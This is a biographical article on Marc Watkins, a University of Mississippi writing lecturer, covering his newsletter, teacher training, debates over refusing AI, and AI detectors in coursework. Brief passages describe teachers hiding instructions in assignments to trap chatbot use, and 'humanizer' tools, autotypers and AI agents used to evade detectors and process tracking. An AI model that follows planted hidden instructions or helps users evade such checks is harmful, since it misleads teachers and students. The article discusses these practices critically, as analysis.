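# Marc Watkins: University of Mississippi writing lecturer and commentator on AI in education

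## Career, university posts and published writing

Marc Watkins is a lecturer in writing and rhetoric and assistant director of academic innovation at the University of Mississippi. He also runs the AI Institute for Teachers, the university's training programme on AI. He writes Rhetorica, a newsletter about AI and education, and articles for the higher-education press. He trained as a fiction writer and came to AI through first-year composition, where software that could write essays caused problems early.

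Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material in response to instructions. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a person or generative AI wrote a text. A learning management system, such as Canvas or Blackboard, is the website a college uses to deliver courses and collect students' work.

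Watkins appeals to teachers partly because he tries AI tools in his own classes and writes about the results, including those that worried him. Derek Bruff, who interviewed him in May 2024 for Intentional Teaching's *AI's Impact on Learning with Marc Watkins*, called the newsletter a "must read". Bruff was not a disinterested judge, since he was then a colleague at Mississippi and has since written a book with Watkins. But Watkins also has readers elsewhere. Ted Underwood (2023), in *we can save what matters about writing at a price*, cited him for the view that surveillance is a worse problem than the one it is meant to fix. Stephen Downes (2026), in *Keeping Up with AI When the Classroom Is the Frontier*, sympathised with his account of teachers struggling to keep up but disagreed with his method. Watkins has an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions for a user, compile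 a digest of AI news, whereas Downes prefers to find and filter his own sources.

### From fiction to first-year writing

Watkins started college well after high school. He told the physicist Eric Mazur in *Reading and Writing in the Age of AI*, a Perusall podcast interview, that he worked, took night classes at a community college in central Missouri, moved on to a commuter university and never lived in a dormitory. His newsletter's description, "notes from a non-traditional student turned educator", refers to this background.

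Watkins earned an MFA in creative writing from Texas State University-San Marcos in 2010, according to his University of Mississippi profile. He has taught at Mississippi since 2011, according to the university's Sarah Isom Center. His courses include both semesters of first-year writing, an introduction to digital media studies and a first-year seminar, some of them online or hybrid. More recently, he has also taught an advanced writing class. In Teaching in Higher Ed's *Skepticism and Curiosity in the Age of AI with Marc Watkins* (2026), he said he had 84 students a semester and needed a full week to return a set of essays.

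His stories and essays have appeared in more than a dozen literary magazines, including *Boulevard*, *StoryQuarterly* and *Third Coast*. His fiction won a Pushcart Prize, which honours work from small presses and magazines. Blackboard, the education software company, gave him a 2018 Catalyst Award for Teaching and Learning for his work with open educational resources, which are teaching materials that anyone may use and adapt for free. He also practises open pedagogy, in which students help make the course materials.

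In 2022 he held a university fellowship, known as WOW, for which he ran workshops for other teachers. The University of Mississippi's *Marc Watkins* page lists sessions in the autumn of 2022 on open pedagogy and on teaching through disruptions after the pandemic. By the spring of 2023 the titles were "Exploring ChatGPT's Impact on Education" and "The Importance of AI Literacy". AI literacy means knowing how AI tools work, what they do well and badly, and when to use or avoid them.

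### Generative AI before ChatGPT

Robert Cummings, an associate professor in Watkins's department, was the first of the Mississippi group to describe an encounter with generative AI. In April 2022 he watched Stanford researchers present ideas about word processors with generative AI built in. He then came across a book on sale at Amazon that generative AI had written in six hours. Cummings, Watkins and Stephen Monroe, the department's chair, began working out what to tell colleagues and students, and in August 2022 members of the department started testing AI assistants in first-year writing courses, as the University of Mississippi reported the following year. Monroe's motto for the effort was "Explore, don't panic."

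People have since slightly overstated the department's head start. Bruff said the department had been experimenting for more than a year before ChatGPT, which does not fit Cummings's own date of April 2022. Watkins's estimate to Mazur, "maybe six months", is about right for the group's first interest. The classroom trials began roughly three months before ChatGPT came out, which was still early because most teachers had no reason to think about this until December.

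Students in those courses tried one tool that helped with research and another that produced counterarguments, then wrote about the experience. Cummings designed the assignments around a common framework he called DEER: define the stages of a project, evaluate an AI tool for each stage, encourage students to explore it, and leave room for reflection. Students wrote 100,000 words of reflections that autumn. According to Watkins, they had explored the tools "tentatively and responsibly", and some had decided against using AI at all. Because the students were writing for their own teachers, their reflections may overstate how responsibly they used the tools. In the Perusall interview, Watkins said that using the tool tended to hide what a student had or had not learned, and that the reflection was the only way to find out.

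In a separate trial, which unsettled him more, Watkins gave first-year students two reading tools, Explainpaper and SciSpace. He told Bruff that he thought this was in autumn 2022, but in a May 2024 post he placed the pilot in "last year". Explainpaper summarises an uploaded document at the user's reading level. Two graduate students in California had built it, partly because one of them found research papers in English hard to read. SciSpace did much the same in several languages. Students who had trouble with reading, or who were working in a second language, said the tools helped them a great deal. Others said they would never have to read again. When Watkins asked how they would feel if he ran their essays through the same software, they objected that reading their work was part of his job.

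Watkins wrote up the trial in a book chapter, *Automated Aid or Offloading Close Reading?*, which appeared in April 2024. The chapter presents student reflections from a small study. Such reflections can show that students liked the software and what they thought it was for. Determining whether anyone's reading got worse would require a study that tests reading with and without the tools over time.

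### University posts

AI changed Watkins's job as well as his subject. In 2023 he was an academic innovation fellow, training staff in generative AI and drawing up policy recommendations for the university, according to his biography at Electronic Book Review. In February 2024, after the host of Every Learner Everywhere's *Strategies for Success* (2024) read out his positions, Watkins remarked that "much of that was just invented this past year".

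Watkins was still a fellow when he recorded his conversation with Bruff in late May 2024. By 13 January 2025, when he spoke online to teachers at Denison University, he was assistant director of academic innovation, according to the university's *Teaching* blog. In the Perusall interview, Mazur introduces him as assistant director and refers to a May 2024 post as having appeared "in May this year", so he was promoted between late May and the end of 2024. He has remained a lecturer throughout.

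### Rhetorica and the "Beyond ChatGPT" series

Rhetorica appears to have started in 2022. In November 2026 a directory entry, Reletter's *Rhetorica*, listed it as four years old with 139 issues. That averages about two issues every three weeks, although the directory calls it a weekly. Issues were less frequent in the autumn of 2026. Every issue is free, and only tens of subscribers pay.

Its best-known series of posts, "Beyond ChatGPT", began in the spring of 2024, after Watkins started looking at how influencers sold AI tools to students on social media. Mississippi had banned TikTok from university computers and Wi-Fi, so staff were unlikely to see the influencers' clips at work, but students watched them using mobile data. Watkins expected to find essay-writing software, but he also found tools for reading, note-taking, research, tutoring and feedback. He concluded that teachers who equated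 generative AI with ChatGPT were missing most of what their students saw.

Watkins played some of the clips to the Every Learner Everywhere audience in February 2024. In one, a law student recommended Unriddle, which summarises documents, as a way to spend less time on reading. Another promoted TurboLearn, which records a lecture and turns it into notes, quizzes and flashcards, on the promise that students would never have to listen. Watkins said he would gladly use TurboLearn at a conference and that it could be a tremendous help to students who have trouble following complex material. He objected to how the products were marketed, and suggested showing such adverts in class and critiquing them with the students. He also criticised an app that answers photographed homework questions, because he said generative AI was very bad at mathematics. That warning was reasonable then but is now out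 of date.

Watkins made the strongest claim of the series in *No One is Talking About AI's Impact on Reading* (May 2024), where he concluded that handing one's reading to AI without thought is a far greater danger to learning than handing over one's writing. He granted that a summary at the right level could immensely benefit neurodiverse students and second-language learners. But he held that a teacher who assigns a difficult text wants students to argue with its author and perhaps change their minds, and a summary gives them little to argue with. Using fiction as a test case, he found that a reading assistant gave a plausible account of the plot of a James Joyce or Flannery O'Connor story but failed completely on the craft. Rewriting a story for younger readers stripped out its style.

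His remedy was friction, meaning effort kept in or added to a task so that students do the thinking it is meant to teach. For reading, this meant having students annotate a text together in software such as Hypothesis or Perusall, so that they slow down and respond to one another.

Mazur, who helped develop Perusall and might have been expected to agree, challenged Watkins by comparing AI to graphing calculators. Thirty years ago mathematicians fought over the calculators because some of them thought students had to keep the skill of plotting functions by hand. Now nobody bans them, and few people miss the slide rule. Mazur asked how much anyone should regret losing a skill that a machine has made unnecessary. Watkins conceded that people might well learn to use AI without losing abilities they need, but he saw problems with its pace and breadth. The tools change again before anyone has worked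 out how to live with the last version, and generative AI affects reading, notes, writing, code and images all at once, whereas a calculator affects mathematics. Those problems explain why adjustment is hard, but they leave Mazur's question about regret mostly open. The better answer is probably the argument in the May post, which nobody made for the slide rule, that close reading is how students learn to judge what they are told, including what a machine tells them.

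Another post covered note-taking. Watkins told Bruff that one possible benefit of software that can capture a lecture is that some teachers might lecture less, though he added that many of them work in halls where the chairs are bolted to the floor. The third post covered automated feedback and how companies market it to students and teachers.

Around the end of 2024, Watkins admitted in *Reading in the Age of Social Media (and AI)* that social media had wrecked his concentration and that he had failed to finish dozens of books that year. He was still unsure how people would use reading assistants, and did not rule out using one himself for studies and similar material.

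The newsletter has since covered a wider range of subjects. Watkins (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Changing Who Gets to Build Software*, wrote about coding by plain-language instruction, which he had not expected to need as a teacher with a background in history and creative writing. He also asked whether universities might stop depending on education-technology companies. In November, Watkins (2026), in *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience*, wrote about privacy. He has students ask their personal ChatGPT account what it knows about them, then put a similar question to the chatbot the university licenses, which retains nothing. In a newer version of the exercise, they have ChatGPT fill a picture of an empty room with what it knows about them. Some students got back pictures of their own dorm rooms, with things they had ordered and posters of topics they had forgotten discussing. In the same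 post, Watkins urges colleges to stop endlessly debating academic integrity and help students manage AI instead.

### Columns, edited work and talks

Watkins's first piece for a wide academic readership seems to have been "AI Will Augment, Not Replace", a guest post that Inside Higher Ed published during the early alarm over ChatGPT. He has written most of his later columns for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. In one, he proposed that everyone at a college, including staff, should routinely disclose any use of generative AI; Academica summarises the column in *The case for normalizing AI disclosure in postsecondary education*. In "Make AI Part of the Assignment" (2024), he wrote about AI misuse and the difficulties that learning needs. In "When AI Does the Reading for Students" (December 2024), he brought the argument of the May post to a larger audience.

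Watkins is also quoted in articles by other writers. His own list for 2024 separates interviews from the articles he wrote. The interviews include the *Chronicle*'s "Professors Ask: Are We Just Grading Robots?" (June) and a November article in EdSurge, an education news site, on whether AI study aids do more harm than good. *The Washington Post* has profiled his work training teachers.

Watkins has edited issues of the journal *Thresholds in Education* with Monroe. He wrote *The Transformers: Imagining the Future of the Teaching of Writing* with six others, including Anna Mills, Maha Bali and Annette Vee, and *The Norton Guide to AI-Aware Teaching* with Vee and Bruff.

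He also speaks widely outside Mississippi. The University of Mississippi lists Stanford, Brigham Young University, the Southeastern Conference and Grammarly among his hosts, and says schools have asked him for help with AI literacy. Grammarly sells writing software to students and colleges, so it has a commercial stake in questions on which Watkins advises teachers. A talk is weak evidence that either influenced the other, and Watkins has publicly criticized how companies market AI to students since at least early 2024, but the connection is relevant to readers of his columns on AI and writing.

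## Training teachers to use, limit or refuse AI

Members of the University of Mississippi's Department of Writing and Rhetoric founded the AI Institute for Teachers, also called the Mississippi AI Institute, in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. That June they ran a two-day seminar for 23 campus faculty members. By September 2024 the institute had trained more than 90, according to the university's *Ole Miss Experts Instruct Public School Teachers on AI Best Practices* (2024).

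The first seminar taught participants to design classroom uses of AI, write course policies, and teach students how to use the tools and judge their output, according to the University of Mississippi's *Writing and Rhetoric Faculty Examines AI Opportunities, Challenges*. The stated goal was to help teachers bring generative AI into their courses. These early descriptions include little about helping teachers who want to keep it out, which Watkins now treats as equally important.

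In July 2024 Watkins, Stephen Monroe and Guy Krueger, the department's assistant chair, took a one-day version to St. Mary's Episcopal School in Memphis. More than 80 teachers came from several schools in the Tennessee Association of Independent Schools, though the university's headline wrongly called them public school teachers. They talked to an AI avatar, generated songs, made lesson plans and reading lists based on their students' interests, and debated the ethics of the technology. Watkins said companies advertise the tools as time-savers and that he wanted teachers to expect more of them than that. He and his colleagues also gave advice on curbing misuse. The public school district of Collierville had booked a session for that November.

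The third institute on campus, in January 2025, had a more philosophical side. Faculty members came with questions about detecting AI use, redesigning assignments and writing syllabus policies. Watkins recounted in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Adopt or Resist?* that he responded with harder ones, such as what it means to teach when machines simulate human thought. By 2026 he was working with faculty every week. He asked them whether the AI rule in their syllabus was a policy or only a personal preference, a question he admitted was "a little bit provocative".

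The head of the upper school at St. Mary's called the Memphis session informative and engaging, and the school's director of college counselling said it had given her direction. These reactions, the attendance figures and a profile in *The Washington Post* are signs of interest, but they don't show whether anyone taught differently afterwards or whether students learned more. Finding that out would require comparing the syllabuses and student work of teachers who attended with those of similar teachers who did not, because people who volunteer for an AI workshop would probably have rethought their courses anyway.

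### Equal support, and its cost to students

Watkins believes a college should support teachers who add friction to limit AI's influence on learning as much as it supports those who work with AI. He told Teaching in Higher Ed in March 2026 that some of the people he trains would happily empty a bucket of water over OpenAI's servers. He wants the sceptics to stay involved and some of the enthusiasts to slow down and ask sceptical questions.

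His university's publicity has not always reflected this. The 2024 article on the Memphis workshop cited a Pew Research Center poll in which a quarter of American teachers said AI tools did more harm than good in schools, and concluded that teachers needed comprehensive training in AI literacy. But those teachers may have known a lot about AI and judged it harmful. If the two choices deserve equal support, doubting AI does not by itself show that a teacher lacks knowledge.

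Watkins acknowledges that supporting every teacher's choice leaves students with conflicting rules. A first-year student may take four or five classes, each with a different AI policy, and could face misconduct charges in one for doing what the teacher of another requires. In the University of Mississippi's *New National Publication Gives Guidance to Teachers on AI*, Watkins says every class needs ground rules on disclosure and transparency, whether or not it allows AI. His own syllabus starts with what he will not use AI for, including email, feedback and letters of recommendation. His students' first assignment is to write a statement of what they want from AI in the course. This probably makes the rules of his class clearer, but his students still have to remember the rules of their other classes.

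Redesigning a course also takes far longer than a two-day seminar. Without time for that work, teachers may be equally free to use, limit or refuse AI but have little support for doing so. In *The Norton Guide To AI-Aware Teaching & Using AI As Provocative Pedagogy*, Watkins praises Yale for paying faculty to redesign courses, whether they want to explore AI, teach its ethics or curb its influence. He also points to the University of Virginia, which trains some faculty members in each department to advise their colleagues. Elsewhere he has called for course releases and sabbaticals for teachers off the tenure track.

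### Engaging with AI and refusing it

In the autumn of 2024, as attitudes toward AI in education grew more negative, Watkins published a Rhetorica post called "Engaging With AI Isn't Adopting AI". Adopting AI means making its use part of a course, while engaging with it, as Watkins uses the term, means learning what the tools do and talking with students about how they use them and how AI is affecting their communities. A teacher can therefore engage with AI and still ban chatbots.

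He followed it in January 2025 with "AI Is Unavoidable, Not Inevitable", which he wrote after moderating a discussion between his colleagues Robert Cummings and Josh Eyler at the winter institute. He calls AI unavoidable because students already have these tools and colleges cannot take them away. He thinks the claim that AI will inevitably transform higher education in a particular way is mostly hype and salesmanship. Colleges can still decide whether to redesign their degrees around AI.

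In the *Chronicle* column, Watkins supported the distinction with the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that had just shaken technology and energy markets and undermined the story that American companies such as OpenAI would always dominate. The example is fair evidence against that prediction, but it does little to support the larger point. A capable new competitor makes AI harder to avoid, but it doesn't show what AI will do to teaching.

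In the more contentious part of the January post, Watkins called the usual reasons for resisting AI valid, among them energy use, privacy, the loss of skills and an ethical objection to taking part. But he also wrote, "I do not believe we can resist something we don't fully understand." He thought that reading articles or trying ChatGPT a few times was not enough to judge what AI does to existing skills or to revise a curriculum.

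In *Marc Watkins is right; my flavor of AI skepticism*, Krause (2025) agreed entirely with Watkins. Steven Krause teaches writing at Eastern Michigan University and spent much of the 2010s studying MOOCs, the free online courses that were expected to upend universities, but he never considered that research an endorsement of them. He went further than Watkins on refusal, calling it "at best willful ignorance" to refuse AI without engaging with it. He recalled senior colleagues in 1998 who would not use email and insisted on handwritten papers, which did not stop the internet from spreading. This analogy conflicts with Watkins's view that people should stop explaining AI by analogy. Krause admitted that the comparison was imperfect because not everyone used AI routinely yet, and he respected colleagues who did not allow AI. He also argued that a teacher who forbids AI cannot tell when a student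 has used it well.

Krause had in mind Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes, who are hard to accuse of ignorance because they had read and published a good deal on the subject. Their "Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies: A Quickstart Guide" calls on the field to refuse the technology. Krause (2024), in *its a witch*, had himself described the guide as nuanced and full of citations, though its sections on what refusal is and how to practise it were still to come.

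Sano-Franchini disputes the idea of inevitability. Much of the evidence she has seen for it "appears to amount to short-term uptake and investment, not sustainable growth". Her examples include a 2025 publication by Watkins and Monroe. She writes that when studies do discuss what the products can do, the results are "often self-reported by companies and measured by company-defined benchmarks". She also cites reports of actual or likely disastrous results in law, medicine and policy work.

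Her doubts about AI's capability have held up poorly. In *Pre-orders now available for the Norton Guide to AI-Aware Teaching* (2026), Bruff noted that the best models were proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. But a model's skill at mathematics does not by itself give a writing teacher a reason to use it, and her distinction between uptake and lasting growth still holds. Watkins does not think AI is inevitable either. His claim that it is "unavoidable" requires only that students are using it, so the two agree more on this point than her citation suggests.

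They differ over how much a person must know before refusing. Watkins is right about designing assignments, since a teacher who has never watched a current model write the essay will misjudge which parts of it still require thought. His argument is much weaker against ethical refusal. Someone who objects to data centres' energy use, or to what companies do with personal data, can learn the relevant facts from good reporting, and more hours with a chatbot would add little.

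Teachers who refuse AI have since gained some institutional backing. *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (March 2026), a blog post critical of the decision, reported that the Conference on College Composition and Communication, the main association of American college writing teachers, had passed a resolution affirming that no student or teacher in a writing class has to open an account with a generative AI tool, prompt one or use one in any other way. The protection for teachers fits easily with Watkins's principle, but students are a harder case. He has noticed many more students asking to opt out, some because they feel that AI-saturated courses are not what they are paying for. He says that a teacher who asks students to use AI should do so deliberately and in line with the course's goals, which leaves open what happens when a student declines.

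Not every critic wants outright refusal. John Warner, author of *More Than Words*, wrote in a January 2025 comment on Watkins's newsletter that the book ends with chapters called Resist, Renew and Explore. His example of what to resist was treating language models as if they were people. In *Generative AI and writing*, Bruff credits the comment with persuading him to read the book.

### The Norton guide

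*The Norton Guide to AI-Aware Teaching* (2026), which Watkins wrote with Annette Vee of the University of Pittsburgh and Derek Bruff of the University of Virginia, offers a method of course planning that gives equal support to teachers who use, limit or refuse AI. AI-aware teaching means planning a course with knowledge of what AI can do and how students use it, whether or not the course allows it. In Perusall's *The Norton Guide to AI-Aware Teaching* (2026), which shares the book's title, Vee said that the three had found some materials for resisting AI and others for engaging with it, and wanted a book centred on teaching that covered both.

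The main idea of W. W. Norton's *The Norton Guide to AI-Aware Teaching* is the order of its steps. According to the contents list, a teacher starts with the goals of the course, then considers how students already use AI and what AI can do, and only then chooses a role for AI, settles on an approach to assessment and drafts a policy. The second half covers assignments and class activities, with separate chapters on reading, writing and research. In 2023, many teachers wrote the policy first because they had to put something about ChatGPT in the syllabus within weeks, and they worked out the reasons later, if at all.

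An imaginary first-year assignment shows how the steps fit together. Students write 1,500 words on whether a town should let a technology company build a data centre nearby. The goal is for them to form their own position and defend it against a serious opponent. The teacher surveys the class anonymously about how they would normally use AI for such an essay, then gives the question to a chatbot. The chatbot will probably produce a competent essay, so the finished text alone cannot show whether a student has met the goal, and the teacher needs to see some of the work that comes before it.

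Suppose the teacher decides against AI and writes a policy that bans it at every stage, explaining that finding a position is the skill the course teaches. Students read printed articles and brainstorm in class, on paper or on laptops with the Wi-Fi off. They take home a claim and a page of notes in their own words, draft from those, and exchange drafts with classmates. Finally, each student spends five minutes telling the teacher what the best objection was and how the essay answers it. Bruff, who had been wary of oral exams, came to think that short conversations like this work well as long as they don't determine the whole grade. They would take seven hours for a teacher with 84 students, as Watkins has had.

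If the teacher allows AI, the early stages hardly change. Bruff describes a "red-light-then-green-light" assignment, in which students brainstorm and draft without AI and may then use it for set purposes. After classmates have reviewed the drafts, students use a prompt the teacher has written to ask a chatbot for the strongest case against their position. They decide which objections to answer, revise, and hand in a short account of what they accepted and rejected. The order, with peer feedback before AI feedback, comes from PAIR, a project at the University of California, Davis. The policy has to state exactly when students may start using AI, because a student who reads only "AI allowed" may reasonably start with the chatbot.

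Both plans keep AI out of the brainstorming, though teachers often hear that brainstorming is a good use for it. Vee called that advice "absolutely the wrong way to go". She said students who begin with a machine's idea find it hard to move away from it and start to doubt their own. Bruff added that some students will resist a shortcut early on if they know they can use AI later. His guess about motivation is plausible, and a department could test it by running the two plans side by side. Under either plan, a student can still go home and have a chatbot write the draft, and Vee conceded that students may ignore a ban.

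The guide's promotion makes the number of students who need this guidance seem clearer than it is. Vee told the Perusall audience that almost all students were already using AI. The university's article on the book cites a study in *Science* which found that about a third of students at major public universities used it regularly, and that 9% had used it to cheat. Vee's claim and the study's findings could both be true if most students use AI only occasionally. But if only a third of a class uses AI regularly, a chatbot exercise would be close to an introduction for many of the other students.

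Norton scheduled the e-book for July 2026 and the paperback for September, and offered the e-book free to instructors already using one of its textbooks. The praise at the book's launch came from interested parties: the publisher, Watkins's university, Bruff's newsletter and Eric Mazur, whose Perusall event also promoted a group reading of the book. At that event, though, fourteen people backed a question from a community college teacher whose students overwhelmingly preferred online courses with no live meetings. The in-class stages of both essay plans would not work for that teacher.

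### AI as a subject for argument

Watkins also suggests teaching about AI, which doesn't require using a chatbot. He thinks AI is some of the best teaching material in a generation because people disagree about it so strongly, and he calls this approach "provocative pedagogy". In 2026 he could point to audiences that had booed graduation speakers for talking about AI, and to towns fighting data centre construction. For teachers with little time, he built a chapter of the Norton guide around class activities that mostly take ten to fifteen minutes. One activity he recommends uses What Uses More, a tool by Jon Ippolito that compares the energy and water use of AI with other everyday technology. Students might compare their chatbot use with the hours they spend watching Netflix.

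He and Monroe also included a long list of questions for class discussion in the introduction to their third volume of essays on AI and education. Some are about policy, such as whether governments should regulate AI and whether children should have access to it. Others are about whether companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deserve trust, what the growing use of AI in churches means, and how people who lose their jobs to AI will find purpose. One is about why most computer scientists doubted neural networks until recently, and how a whole field of experts could be caught off guard.

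The list also includes the question "Does AI pose an existential threat to humanity?" Watkins and Monroe do not answer it, and they say that none of the questions has a clear answer. That suits a writing class, where students need something they can argue about. But a teacher who wanted a serious debate on extinction would need to find readings on both sides, because the one book Watkins and Monroe recommend by name, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, is about OpenAI.

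Some of the questions seem open but contain assumptions. "How will AI compromise individual privacy?" presupposes that it will, and another question presupposes a gap between corporate marketing and reality. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a student who disagrees has to challenge the question before answering it. The list also includes the environmental impact of data centres, which is partly a matter of measurement, so students should look up the figures before debating it.

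Students can also write unoriginal papers about a contested subject. At the Perusall event, Vee described a class in which Piers Gelly had received rather generic papers. He had the students read their titles aloud, and nearly all were some version of "Navigating the Digital Age: AI and...". Each student had thought the idea was interesting because they hadn't seen everyone else's.

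## AI detection, disclosure and friction in student writing

When papers are as alike as the ones Gelly received, many teachers suspect a chatbot, and some use software to check. In March 2025, in *When Algorithms Watch You Write*, Watkins objected both to AI detectors, which judge the finished text, and to process tracking, which records a student's keystrokes, time spent writing and anything pasted in, and lets a teacher replay it all. Grammarly had launched a tracker called Authorship the previous autumn, at first for students who feared a false accusation and had little defence against one. Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism checker, was now offering teachers its own tracker, Clarity, as a paid add-on.

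Watkins says AI detectors often label human writing as AI-written. He says process tracking does not, but that a student can defeat it by opening a chatbot in another tab and retyping its answer.

His other objections concern trust. He describes drafting and deleting paragraphs of the post, some of them rants, and says he would be "mortified" if anyone could see the whole process. He imagines one student who grumbles about a smug professor in a draft and then remembers the recording, and another who sticks to simple words so that nobody sees misspellings. Most writers will recognise this worry about drafts. He also objects that colleges presume teachers are trustworthy and students are not. He expects companies to train AI on the essays that teachers upload to detectors, and can picture state legislatures imposing similar tracking on teachers, but he gives no evidence for either prediction.

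Both lines of argument go back to 2023. Underwood cited Watkins's view of surveillance that year, and *Academic Integrity*, an online chapter from eCampusOntario, cites a 2023 piece of his for the claim that detectors are too inaccurate to trust. In late 2024 he still wrote without qualification that detection was unreliable in academic work. In the March 2025 post he accepts that such tools may have a place in a formal misconduct investigation, though not in the hands of untrained teachers. He says he has thought so for years, so his emphasis may have changed more than his view. In December 2025 he published "Our Response to AI Cannot Be Adversarial". *AI Detection and Accountability* (Blomquist, Long and Gladd, 2026), a chapter of an Idaho guide for college teachers, summarises his position as the view that an adversarial stance is counterproductive for everyone, which doesn't depend on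 detectors' error rates.

Watkins is most critical of teachers who try to catch AI use by hiding an instruction in the assignment, such as a request to mention a banana. *Deceptive Assessment Has No Place in Education* argues that screen readers pick up the hidden text, so an honest student might follow the instruction, and that newer models may recognise the trick. His main complaint is that teachers who deceive students abandon the honesty they are trying to enforce. He predicts that a student punished this way would probably win an appeal, and thinks they should, but he cites no cases.

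### How detectors work and what their errors cost

An AI detector gives a text a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags it if the score reaches a set threshold. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because chatbots tend to choose likely words. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI text to distinguish between the two. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags, and a false negative is an AI-written text that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

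An invented example shows why a small error rate matters. A college collects 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. The detector catches 160 of those (80%) and misses 40. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 8 of the 800 essays that students wrote themselves, so about 5% of the 168 flagged essays come from innocent students. If the rate is 4%, it wrongly flags 32 essays, or one in six of the 192 flagged.

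The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many students use AI. If AI had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector with the 1% false positive rate would flag 16 of them and about 10 honest ones, so nearly four in ten accusations would be wrong. Bruff wrote about this effect in *The paradox of the false positive* in 2023, shortly before Turnitin's detector was due to reach campuses.

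Northern Illinois University reports that Bloomberg tested two detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 500 essays written before generative AI and found false positive rates of 1% to 2%. The university notes that the United States has 2.235 million first-time college students. If each wrote ten essays, a 1% rate would produce more than 220,000 false flags.

The consequences of an AI-detection flag depend on who reviews it. *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, an ABA Journal article, reports the University at Buffalo's statement that instructors must have further evidence before it will find against a student. A petition over detection there drew more than 1,000 signatures. An essay from the CUNY Graduate Center describes a LaGuardia student whose instructor cleared the paper but still added a warning about Grammarly. Eric Wang, Turnitin's vice-president for AI, told the newsletter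 writer Adam Sparks that false positives "cannot go to zero" and that no teacher should fail a student on Turnitin's result alone.

### How accurate detectors have become

The best detectors are now much better than Watkins's posts suggest. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages from before 2020 to be sure people had written them. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote a counterpart to each passage. The researchers ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on output from the much older GPT-2. They also put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to get past detectors.

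| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | AI texts missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | Almost none if long, few if short |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | About 5% if long, up to 21% if short |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | About half or more in most genres |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | Many |

The ranges cover the different genres and, for missed texts, the different AI models. They make every detector look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these same passages. Pangram did nearly as well at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where it flagged no human passages and missed fewer than 3% of the AI ones, whereas OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

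Jabarian and Imas advise an institution to decide how many false positives it can tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to match. When they capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, Pangram still caught about 99% of AI text. If both rates held for the 1,000 hypothetical essays, Pangram would flag about 198 of the 200 AI-written ones and at most 4 of the human-written ones.

The test's result may not hold for real coursework, because the test included no student essays and no drafts that a person and a chatbot had written together, which are common in student work and harder to classify. Blomquist, Long and Gladd give the example of a student who writes her own essay, corrects the grammar with Grammarly and gets flagged. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* cites a 2025 study in which detectors often gave very different scores to the same text on repeated runs.

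Anna Mills, a writing teacher who once firmly opposed detectors, now uses them alongside many other strategies. In *A brief update* (February 2026), however, she reported that Turnitin's detector seemed less reliable than before and that she was having more stressful meetings with students. She wondered whether the algorithm had changed, and would like independent testing of detectors and their updates to be compulsory. Jabarian and Imas did not test Turnitin. In October, Joseph Reagle (2026) described a student who had apparently edited AI prose until it passed Pangram, though it kept a typical chatbot phrase. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier, 2026) describes similar contests in courts, hiring and academic peer review.

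The evidence that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language is also less settled than critics often assume. In early 2023 Priscila Schilaro Santa Rosa, then a graduate assistant, wrote about her life as an international student and ran the text through Turnitin, which labeled it 100% AI-generated (Santa Rosa and Rankins-Robertson, 2026, *AI Detectors Can Stop International Students from Plagiarizing*). A Stanford study that year found the same bias in several detectors. According to Blomquist, Long and Gladd, later research, particularly on Turnitin, has not reproduced it for text written entirely by humans.

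Watkins's claim that detection is unreliable is therefore out of date when a teacher uses one of the best detectors on a long text written entirely by AI. It still holds for drafts that mix human and AI writing, and for the weak free tools a teacher might find online.

### What an accurate detector would leave unsolved

Even with a perfect detector, teachers would still be scanning every essay on suspicion, often with no training in what to do after a positive result. The detector also would not show whether a student had learned anything. Mark Bassett, an academic-integrity specialist, argued in a 2026 paper that detectors are black boxes and so should not be used in a fair disciplinary process. That objection weakens as error rates fall, since people accept results from many instruments they cannot explain. But an accused student still needs more specific evidence than a score to respond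 to.

Watkins's worry about exposed drafts applies only to process tracking, because a detector analyzes just the finished essay. An accurate detector might reduce the demand for tracking, since fewer students would need a record of their writing process to clear their names.

In *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly*, Mills largely liked Authorship, which labels each chunk of text by its apparent origin. She stresses that students should choose whether to take part and should control the report. In *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer*, Potkalitsky respects that position but fears it makes surveillance seem normal. An article from the International Center for Academic Integrity calls the replay of a student's writing a form of digital proctoring that turns an essay into a closed exam. Students under suspicion may not feel free to refuse, because declining to show the recording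 makes them look guilty. The recording may also prove little, since it can be faked. Mills has written about a student who faked a document's history with an autotyper, a program that types text at human speed, and AI agents can also be used to get around the tracker.

### Disclosure and reflection

Watkins prefers disclosure, in which students state whether and how they used AI in an assignment. In *Make AI Part of the Assignment* (The Chronicle of Higher Education, 2024), he also asked students to evaluate that use, and shared a form for doing so, the *AI-Assisted Learning Template*.

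Students first label any AI-generated material and name the tool. As an example, the form includes a label for itself, which states that Claude 3.5 suggested some of its categories and questions, which Watkins then rewrote. Next, students tick statements about how they used AI, from not at all to close collaboration, at each of five stages: ideas, research, planning, writing and editing. Finally, they answer questions about what AI helped them discover, where it got in the way and what worries them about it. The form asks them to write these answers without AI.

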